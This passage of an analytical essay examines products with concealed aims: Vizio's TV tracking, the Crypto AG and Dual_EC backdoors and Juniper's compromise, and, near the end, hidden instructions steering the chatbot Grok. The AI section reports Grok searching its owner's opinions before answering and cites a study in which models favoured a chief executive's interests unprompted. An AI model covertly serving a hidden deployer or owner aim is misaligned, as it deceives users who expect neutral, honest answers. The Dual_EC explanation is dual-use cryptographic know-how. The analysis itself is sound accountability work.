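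GM probably couldn't have earned the same money openly. Insurers already offer discounts to drivers who agree to tracking, and hardly anyone would risk a higher premium so that GM could collect $2. The sales depended on drivers not knowing about them, whereas Vizio's data business didn't depend on secrecy.

### Vizio's televisions

Many televisions can identify whatever is on their screens, using a technique called automatic content recognition. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) compares it to Shazam, the app that recognises songs. Every second, a Vizio television captured a selection of pixels from the picture, which Vizio matched to a database of programmes, films and advertisements. Because this method used the picture itself, it worked for cable, streaming devices and DVDs. According to the FTC, Vizio collected as many as 100 billion data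 points a day.

Vizio sold the viewing histories to advertisers and others. It also gave data companies each television's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The companies matched it to a household and could add details such as age, income and education. Vizio's contracts barred them from identifying people by name, but advertisers can target people without knowing their names.

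Vizio began the tracking in February 2014 and also installed the software remotely on older sets, so people who had bought an ordinary television later owned one with a covert objective. The only sign was a setting called "Smart Interactivity", which Vizio said "enables program offers and suggestions", though the FTC alleged that it provided neither.

The news organisation ProPublica exposed the tracking in November 2015, according to AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication. In February 2017 Vizio agreed to pay the FTC and New Jersey $2.2 million over the tracking on 11 million televisions, or 20 cents each. It also had to ask for consent and delete the data it had collected before March 2016.

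#### The data business after exposure

Vizio's customers in the advertising industry were alarmed at first. AdExchanger's *Vizio Suit Forces Agencies And Vendors To Rethink Their Use* reported that some had suspended business with it, and that agencies' lawyers had become wary of all television data. The head of a rival, Samba TV, said his customers refused to work with anyone who used Vizio's data, though he had an interest in saying so.

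Vizio's data business soon recovered. Later in 2017 the analytics company iSpot.tv extended its licence for data from about 7.7 million Vizio televisions by seven years, according to AdExchanger's *Vizio's Data Business Is Back*. Vizio's salespeople now used consent as a selling point, telling buyers that every owner had opted in. A former advertising executive said many people considered it the cleanest data of its kind.

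In October 2018 Vizio agreed to pay another $17 million to settle a class action covering about 16 million televisions. Gibbs Law Group (2018), which represented the owners, said this was more than Vizio had earned from licensing viewing data over the three years in question. The licensing figure came from a sealed statement by Vizio's senior director of accounting, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Settlement*.

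In the first quarter of 2024, Vizio made a gross profit of $88.3 million on its platform business, which is mostly advertising, and a gross loss of $7.2 million on devices (Digital TV News, *VIZIO reports Q1 2024 financial results*). That February, Walmart agreed to buy the company for about $2.3 billion to speed up the growth of its own advertising business (Walmart, 2024).

#### What concealment had gained

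Vizio earned its 2024 advertising profits after it had started telling owners about the tracking, so those profits did not come from concealment. The licensing revenue from the years of secret tracking is a better measure of the gain, but it is too high because many owners would have agreed if Vizio had asked. The 7.7 million sets in the iSpot deal were 70% of the FTC's total, or 48% of the class action's. If owners would have consented at those rates from the start, concealment accounted for at most about $5 million to $9 million of the revenue. Vizio paid at least twice that, $19.2 million, in the two settlements.

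The consent rate is uncertain, though. Vizio's first consent screen offered "agree" and "settings", which the class settlement replaced with "accept" and "decline", according to VIZIO. Some people who pressed "agree" may only have wanted to watch television. If more owners would have refused when asked plainly, concealment was worth more to Vizio than the consent rate indicates.

Vizio may also have gained a head start. By the time it had to ask permission, it had the technology and customers, one of whom said Vizio had by far the most televisions collecting data. Nobody has estimated the value of any head start. But ProPublica had reported in 2015 that Samsung and LG collected data only from people who opted in, so Vizio could probably have built the business without hiding the collection.

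### The Texas suits against television makers

On 15 December 2025 Texas sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). It accused them of recording what people watched without consent and selling the information for targeted advertising. Two of the five had supposedly asked for permission ten years earlier. Collection can still be covert when there is a consent screen, because people can opt in without knowing what they are agreeing to.

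Texas withdrew its case against LG after eight days, once a judge had refused to issue a restraining order (Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025)). But LG settled with the state on 11 May 2026, agreeing to show owners a pop-up explaining the collection and to stop collecting viewing data without informed consent, according to FOX 26 Houston's *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection*. Samsung had accepted similar terms in February, while maintaining that its televisions "do not spy on consumers" (FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*). Neither settlement resolved the claims against Sony, Hisense and TCL.

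A second state, Nebraska, sued TCL in November 2026 over similar allegations, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026). Private plaintiffs have had less success. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed most of a proposed class action against Sony but let two claims proceed.

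Better consent screens will help only if televisions stop collecting data when their owners refuse. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* described research in November 2026 which found that on some platforms, content recognition continued after the user opted out. If that is right, even an owner who reads every notice and refuses can't prevent the collection. Ignoring an opt-out would also be easier to prove than most deception, because a researcher can turn off content recognition and check whether the television keeps sending data.

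### Orders to delete models

Vizio had to delete old viewing data, but deletion may take little away from a firm that has already trained a model on its data. A firm could delete every improperly obtained photograph, for example, and still have a working face-recognition system, because the model's parameters retain what it learned from the photographs. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to destroy their models and algorithms as well.

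Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. Everalbum also used faces from their photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses. NBC News reported on this in 2019. A settlement announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as face data taken without consent.

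Such an order can cost a firm far more than the data was worth. Suppose a firm spends $50 million on training a model, and 2% of the training data came from customers it had deceived. The firm usually can't reliably remove only that 2% from the finished model, so it may have to discard the model and train another. It would then lose the system it took the data to build, while a competitor that had asked permission would keep its own.

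In practice the orders have done less damage than this. Everalbum had already closed the Ever app in 2020 and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its latest face-recognition model used none of the app's photographs. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and told employees not to reveal it. In 2023 it had to delete algorithms built on images of its shoppers, three years after it had stopped using the system. Cambridge Analytica, which received the first such order in 2019, was already bankrupt.

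The FTC imposed this remedy in only about ten cases between 2019 and early 2024, and some of those involved location or browsing data more than trained models. One difficulty is that the model may belong to a company other than the one that collected the data. In GM's case, the brokers wanted to build a driver rating. California's settlement requires GM to delete its driving data and to request that the brokers delete theirs, but the published terms don't mention any rating already built from the data. Regulators also have trouble checking compliance, because a model's parameters don't readily show which photographs or journeys it was trained on.

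### Whether the fines were too small

One objection is that large companies can easily afford these penalties. In 2023 Google agreed to pay Washington state $39.9 million after the state alleged that its settings misled people into thinking they controlled the collection of their location data (Washington State Attorney General's *AG more than doubles Washington recovery by rejecting multistate settlement*). Google's parent company took in that much revenue about every 75 minutes in 2022. GM's state settlements were less than 9% of its $2.7 billion net income for 2025.

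These comparisons show that the companies could bear the cost, but not that they profited. GM lost heavily on its data sales, even though the penalty was small compared with its total income. Nobody has published what Google earned from people who would have switched the tracking off, so whether it profited is unknown. Google also had to pay many states besides Washington. A group of 40 others received $391.5 million in 2022, and Texas obtained $1.375 billion in 2025 for a wider set of privacy claims.

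The objection is stronger once we account for the chance that a company escapes exposure. Vizio paid roughly two to four times what it had gained from concealment, if the estimate from its later consent rate is about right. A penalty of that size makes concealment unprofitable on average only if the chance of exposure and punishment is above roughly a quarter to a half. GM's penalty would deter a company at a much lower chance, but in 2020 GM's managers had no reason to expect one that large. The best-known precedent was Vizio, which had paid regulators 20 cents per television and then about a dollar per television in the class action.

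## Secret access built in for governments

The companies that sold driving and viewing data eventually had to answer to regulators. A government that secretly reads other people's messages faces less legal risk, because the authority that would normally investigate the deception may have ordered it.

A *backdoor* is a hidden way to enter or control a system, usable by whoever holds its secret. Encryption products scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, with the stated objective of protecting the customer from everyone else. A product with a backdoor also has a covert objective, which is to give the holder of the secret access to the customer's messages.

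A customer is unlikely to notice a backdoor in daily use. A foreign ministry whose cipher machines have one for the US government can still send messages that its neighbours can't read, and the machines never have suspicious breakdowns like those alleged in Newag's trains.

### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, whose governments used them for diplomatic, military and intelligence messages. From June 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company in equal shares. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reconstructs the operation from an internal CIA history finished in 2004 and a German oral history of 2008. The people who ran the operation contributed to both histories, which therefore probably present it too favourably, but American and German officials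 did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

The arrangement began in 1951, when Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, had dinner with his friend William Friedman, an American cryptologist, and agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other customers got older, weaker models. In the 1960s Hagelin needed help with electronics, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, provided it. In 1967 Crypto brought out an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed completely.

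A machine of this kind generates a stream of apparently random characters and combines it with the message. If the stream never repeats and nobody can predict it, an eavesdropper learns nothing. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a designer could build a circuit whose stream looked endless but repeated at fairly short intervals. When two stretches of encrypted text share the same stream, a code-breaker can subtract one from the other. The stream cancels out and leaves a mixture of two ordinary messages, which a computer can separate. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but according to Miller the weakened designs sometimes cut months of code-breaking to seconds. Crypto made at least two versions of every product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else.

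In the 1980s Crypto's machines at times accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. American spies could read 80% to 90% of Iran's communications. Miller reports that the figure would probably have been below 10% if Iran had used other machines, which is an unusually direct estimate of what concealment gained. The two agencies also split the profits from selling the machines to the customers they spied on. Crypto's sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975.

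The operation missed its most important targets, the Soviet Union and China, which suspected that the company had Western ties and never bought its machines.

#### Keeping the secret inside the company

Only one member of Crypto's new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The owners concealed their identities by using a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates and don't have to be registered in anyone's name. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how Hagelin had set up a similar structure around 1950 to reduce his taxes. More than 250 people worked for Crypto by the mid-1970s, and nearly all of them believed they were making secure machines.

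Crypto's own engineers were the main danger to the secret. The company needed good cryptographers to keep its customers' confidence, but they kept noticing that its algorithms were poor. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. An engineer named Peter Frutiger had apparently fixed the machines on his visits to Damascus. The chief executive, who knew who the owners were, fired him. This infuriated the CIA, because Frutiger had worked out the secret and was now free to talk about it.

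A year later Crypto hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. Crypto built the algorithm into 50 machines before executives put a stop to it. They sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

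These incidents support the fourth premise, about damage while the secret holds. The owners were paying talented engineers and preventing them from doing their jobs. But, as at Volkswagen, they responded by hiding the weaknesses better. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whose reputation was strong enough to silence the research department. He met American and German code-breakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to Crypto. The weaknesses now had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and to look like human error if anyone found them.

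#### The scares

In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. It was right to worry, since the Americans had passed intelligence to Britain. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler, but that Argentina's main Crypto machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying Crypto machines.

Four years later President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Anyone listening could infer that the Americans had read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and in 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the company's owners. Iran held him for nine months, until Crypto paid $1 million that the BND had secretly provided.

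Bühler came home suspicious and talked to journalists. In 1994 he appeared on a Swiss television programme that also featured Frutiger, whose identity was hidden. Crypto's chief executive went on television to deny what he knew to be true, a performance that, according to the CIA history, "may have saved the program". In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published more details of the company's links to the NSA. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost at once.

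Swiss federal police also investigated, but gave up without establishing who owned the company, which the country's foreign intelligence service could have told them. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that the service had reliable information from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines. The service told neither the police's political superiors nor its own. According to an English account, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew. They used the information to read foreign messages themselves, later with American consent.

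#### Why customers kept buying

Customers had heard the rumours but couldn't check them, because few had the first-rate code-breakers needed to tell a strong algorithm from a weakened one that passes the usual statistical tests. The Swiss authorities, by contrast, could inspect the machines they bought and even influence their design, and GPDel assumes that Crypto never sold them weak ones.

Governments may also have trusted the machines because other governments used them. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman who bought Crypto's international business in 2018, reasoned in a similar way. He told Miller that he had dismissed the allegations as "just rumors". He assumed that the governments using the machines had tested them thoroughly and would have stopped using them if anything was wrong.

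Switching suppliers might not have helped customers much either. After the Germans withdrew, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. According to the English account, a Swiss rival, Omnisec, also sold weakened devices, including to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS. Many poorer countries never got round to replacing equipment that appeared to work.

A customer who found out could cancel its contract but had little legal recourse. It would have had to prove who owned Crypto's shares and then persuade a court to act against the CIA. No regulator had as much power over Crypto as California's regulator had over Volkswagen.

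#### The German exit and the revelation

German officials had long been uneasy about spying on allies such as Italy, Spain and Greece, and after Bühler's arrest they feared a political backlash in Europe if the operation was exposed. In 1993 they agreed to sell their half of the company to the CIA for $17 million, about six times what they had paid for it in 1970, not adjusted for inflation. The CIA was less worried about offending Europeans and kept the operation going.

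By leaving, the Germans gave up assured access to the intelligence to avoid a possible embarrassment. The news came out 27 years later and implicated them anyway.

Crypto was losing money by the mid-1990s, and the American government kept it in business. The company mattered less as free, strong encryption spread to ordinary computers and phones. Its owners sold the remaining assets in 2018 for an estimated $50 million to $70 million. Miller and his German and Swiss colleagues published the full story in February 2020, after the operation had ended.

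At an exposure rate of 5% a year, the secret would have had about an 8% chance of lasting the fifty years from 1970 to 2020. At 20% a year, the chance would have been about one in 70,000. The rate for Crypto was probably low, but a secret that became famous for lasting so long is weak evidence about secrets in general.

#### Who calls it a success, and who paid

The people responsible for the operation remain proud of it. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA in the late 1970s, told Miller that he had no qualms at all. Outsiders who studied the operation largely agree that it worked. Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon*, calls it probably one of the most successful intelligence operations of our time, but argues that such extreme secrecy left almost nobody able to hold the agencies to account. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring judge its effectiveness similarly. Switzerland's neutrality had helped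 to sell the machines, yet Philippe Bauer, a member of the Swiss parliamentary inquiry, described the eavesdropping as a service to the country, according to Swissinfo.

The operation harmed other people. Customers' secrets were exposed, and Bühler spent nine months in prison. Former engineers told Miller that they felt they had cheated their clients. Linde's company, Crypto International, had no part in the operation, but the Swiss government suspended its export licences while prosecutors investigated. Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise* reports that the company expected to lay off 83 of its 85 staff. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court left the licence applications suspended (*Crypto Affair*, 2020). GPDel had found no legal justification for suspending the general licences. The suspension also caused a dispute with Sweden, which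 was waiting for the firm's goods (Schneier, *Swiss-Swedish Diplomatic Row Over Crypto AG*, 2020).

Crypto AG is therefore a strong counterexample to both the second and third premises. Exposure seems to have done the CIA very little harm compared with the benefit of decades of intelligence. The officials who made the decisions had long since retired, and Widman received a medal.

### The random-number standard

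Crypto's owners could keep its algorithms secret because they controlled the company. Getting a backdoor into products made by many companies is harder, since each company needs to know how to build it.

A government can gain secret access by putting a backdoor in a public standard. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published several recommended methods for generating these numbers, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had designed.

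The trick is easiest to see with ordinary numbers. Suppose a generator holds a secret number s. It gives out 3 × s as its "random" output, then replaces s with 21 × s. If s is 5, the output is 15 and the next secret is 105. An eavesdropper who sees the 15 and knows that 21 is 7 times 3 can multiply 15 by 7 to get 105, and from that calculate every later output.

With ordinary numbers anyone could find the 7 by division. Dual_EC uses two points on an elliptic curve, Q and P, instead of the 3 and the 21. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody has published a practical way to look at two such points and find the multiplier that connects them. At each step, the generator calculates

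output = x(s × Q)

next secret = x(s × P)

where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

so multiplying the point behind the output by d gives the next secret. The output leaves out a small part of the coordinate, but the holder of d only has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is quick work for a computer. Everyone else sees numbers that look perfectly random.

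Whoever chose the two points could have chosen d first. According to the technology publication CIO, the NSA generated the standard's default Q, with no guarantee that it did so at random.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, about a year after NIST published the standard. They could prove that a backdoor was possible, but not that anybody had the key. NIST kept recommending Dual_EC for six more years. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness. NIST withdrew its recommendation that month.

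Dual_EC was much easier to expose than Crypto's machines, because a standard has to be public for companies to use it. Any mathematician could examine it without buying anything or knowing anyone at the NSA. Yet the mathematics alone didn't persuade many people to change what they were doing. As with Crypto, they carried on through years of plausible suspicion until documents from inside an intelligence agency became public.

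### Juniper and the stolen entrance

The American company Juniper Networks had used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls since 2008. These firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt the traffic organisations send over the internet. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in the firewalls' software that could let an attacker decrypt that traffic.

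Checkoway and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software. Juniper had replaced the standard's Q with its own and has never explained how it chose that value. In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another, which required almost no other changes. The intruders presumably knew the d that went with their new Q, which would have let them read VPN traffic they intercepted. The change also stopped anyone who knew the d for Juniper's earlier Q from reading that traffic.

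Juniper thought it had a safeguard because its software was supposed to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, to hide the raw numbers an attacker needs. But a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in Cryptography Engineering (2015) that Dual_EC is safe only if no small bug ever leaks about 30 bytes of its raw output. Juniper's software sent 32 bytes at a time, unencrypted, whenever it set up a connection. An earlier version had sent 20, too few for the attack. Juniper's own engineers apparently made all these changes in the same 2008 release, and the company has refused to say why.

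Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the devices, installed their own Q and decrypted connections using only captured traffic, which confirmed that the attack works. They could not determine whether anyone had held a key to Juniper's original Q. If nobody had, Juniper's design was dangerous but served no covert objective before an intruder turned it into a backdoor.

A backdoor serves whoever holds the key, and who holds it can change. The NSA calls access that only it can use "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". Dual_EC looked like a good way to achieve this, because finding d from the published points is practically impossible. The intruders at Juniper didn't need to find d, because they replaced the constant in Juniper's software with their own. Official releases carried their constant for about three years, in products that the US government used. In October 2013 Juniper publicly assured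 customers that it used its own points, but its devices were using the intruders'.

A defender of secret access could reply that people who can edit a company's source code will get in without it. Somebody also added a secret password to Juniper's software that gave full control of the devices without relying on Dual_EC. Juniper found both changes in the same review, so the altered Q didn't stay hidden much longer than the password. But logging in with a password can leave traces, while reading intercepted traffic leaves none on the device. No test of the output could have distinguished the new Q from the old one, either.

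This is the best evidence so far for the fourth premise. A deployer who builds in secret access can lose control of it, and secrecy makes the loss hard to notice because the people checking the system don't know the access exists. Knowledge of Crypto's weaknesses also spread, though with less harm to the CIA. Swiss intelligence used them, and so did the services of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France, which shared the details among themselves.

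### The price of suspicion

Fear of backdoors can hurt a company even if it has never built one. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip it had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said that experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

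Nvidia denied the allegation immediately. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, as a warning.

The H20 had earned Nvidia $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the United States began requiring export licences for it. Washington agreed to grant licences that summer, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and it brought in only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything in China from the more powerful H200, which Washington had cleared for sale, and didn't know whether China would allow the chip to be imported.

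It's hard to say how much of this was due to the alleged backdoor. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and stronger local competition for the missing orders. The security concern may have been partly a pretext, but it was believable, and Nvidia couldn't easily disprove it with a denial, since Crypto's chief executive had also given a convincing one on television.

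Switzerland drew a similar lesson from Crypto AG. GPDel concluded that it would be irresponsible for the federal government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because Swiss officials can inspect a product properly only if its maker develops and builds it in Switzerland. Foreign companies whose products contain no secret access would lose that business too.

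## Hidden political and personal instructions in language models

A weakened Crypto machine treated every message the same way, and Volkswagen's software followed a fixed rule that its engineers could adjust. A deployer who hides an aim in a language model has less control over it, because the model has to interpret the aim again in every conversation.

Suppose a system prompt includes the sentence "when users mention back pain, speak well of this brand of mattress". An if-then rule would add an advertisement whenever the words "back pain" appeared. A language model takes in the system prompt and the user's message as one text and generates a reply that fits both. It may praise the mattress to someone whose back hurts because of a kidney infection. It may also go further than the deployer intended and talk a customer out of seeing a doctor. If the customer asks why it keeps mentioning mattresses,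 it may repeat the instruction.

The deployer can avoid that last problem by changing the model itself, which leaves no written instruction for it to repeat. But such a change can also affect unrelated answers. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a version of its chatbot, Claude, in which it had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, this version advised a user with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. The result was funny because Anthropic had announced the change, but it would have caused trouble for a deployer with something to hide.

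### Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". On X, Musk's social network, people tag Grok in public threads and ask it to settle arguments. Anyone could therefore compare its odd replies on X, whereas officials deceived by Uber's Greyball had to compare phones to notice anything.

#### February: sources to ignore

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, several X users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read the prompt, so finding the instruction took no technical skill.

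Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved at any point and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He thought the episode showed that the system was working.

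Removing the line may not have restored the old answers. Tests in April found that Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other methods, such as fine-tuning. When someone called for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". If xAI did soften the answers deliberately, it made a change that nobody could read and that lasted longer than the one in the prompt.

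#### May: "white genocide"

On 14 May, Grok began telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had asked how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name, another had asked about a baseball player's salary, and a third had posted a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the replies the same day, and other news organisations reproduced them. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

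xAI answered reporters after more than a day. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

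Whoever made the change presumably wanted Grok to take a particular line when users asked about South Africa, but the subject appeared in replies to people who had asked for baseball statistics. Several users also received replies stating that Grok had instructions to treat the claimed genocide as real. Volkswagen's software could not have disclosed its instructions to drivers in this way. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a chatbot's output very quickly, without regard for the effect on everything else.

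On 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources. According to The Decoder, this could be a side effect of an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives". But the text of that instruction comes from Grok itself, and chatbots often make things up, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

#### July: the extremist replies

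In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By early July, according to Fortune (2025), Grok's prompt included an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". X users noticed immediately, and xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with its users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologised late on 11 July and said an update had restored outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. By removing instructions and testing the results, xAI identified three lines as the main cause. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,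 and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

None of those lines mentions Hitler or any political party. But in a thread full of hate speech, a reply that matches the tone and keeps people engaged will contain more hate speech. xAI said that the lines led Grok to put the thread ahead of its core values. The company deleted the outdated code and published the new prompt.

This account may be incomplete. Several reports linked the replies to another instruction, in Grok's ordinary prompt, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction after the episode, then restored it within about a week. It's unclear how much each instruction contributed.

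#### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of all this. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes checked what Musk thought before giving its own opinion. The programmer Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how its visible reasoning log showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, followed by the answer "Israel". Other users saw similar searches about abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango didn't produce one, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

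Willison doubted that anyone had ordered this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk's opinions. When a user asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok had inferred that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. On 15 July xAI gave essentially the same explanation. It added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

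Other models also defer to powerful people without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tended to favour the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, with no instruction to do so. The fact that a model serves its owner is therefore weak evidence that the owner gave it a covert objective.

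#### What nobody has established

xAI's own statements are the only public evidence that employees acted without approval in February and May. The company has not named either employee or explained why one of them made the May change. Many people suspected Musk of ordering that change because he often repeats claims about violence and discrimination against white South Africans, but nobody has produced evidence that he did. xAI's apology for the July incident identified the harmful lines, but not who wrote them or decided to use them.

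If employees did act alone, xAI didn't impose the hidden aims of February and May and was partly a victim of them. Other deployers should still be worried that a single employee was able to change what a widely used product told people about politics.

#### How well the steering worked

Musk was open about some of his changes to Grok's answers. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk posted that he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WUSF (2025). Anyone who had read his post could discount the new answer, but a user who had seen only xAI's advertising of political neutrality would have had no reason to do so.

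The *New York Times* measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that in May, for example, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but in July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

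By 11 July more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times* passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). On average, the answers moved in the direction xAI wanted.

A more recent test shows how hard it is to infer a hidden instruction from a political slant. In October 2026, a research studio called Convovo made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were more one-sided than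 Grok's, though there's no sign that OpenAI had told the model to favour Democrats.

Grok's choices seemed to depend heavily on what it found online. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some of the requests to Grok. Those instructions could be anything from the date to a political order.

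Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, also has a slant, but it doesn't obviously serve Musk's candidates. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats, and its biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's. It did not treat Republicans more favourably in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money.

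#### What it cost xAI

Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot's July replies insulted President Erdoğan, and its remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

In the United States the commercial damage looks small. On 14 July, six days after the replies, xAI announced a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). A separate deal to offer Grok across the federal government reportedly fell through because of the replies, but xAI signed it in the autumn, after a government safety team had tested Grok, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). Agencies could get the models for 42 cents until March 2027,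 and xAI's rivals were charging $1 or less, so the delay can't have cost xAI much in direct sales.

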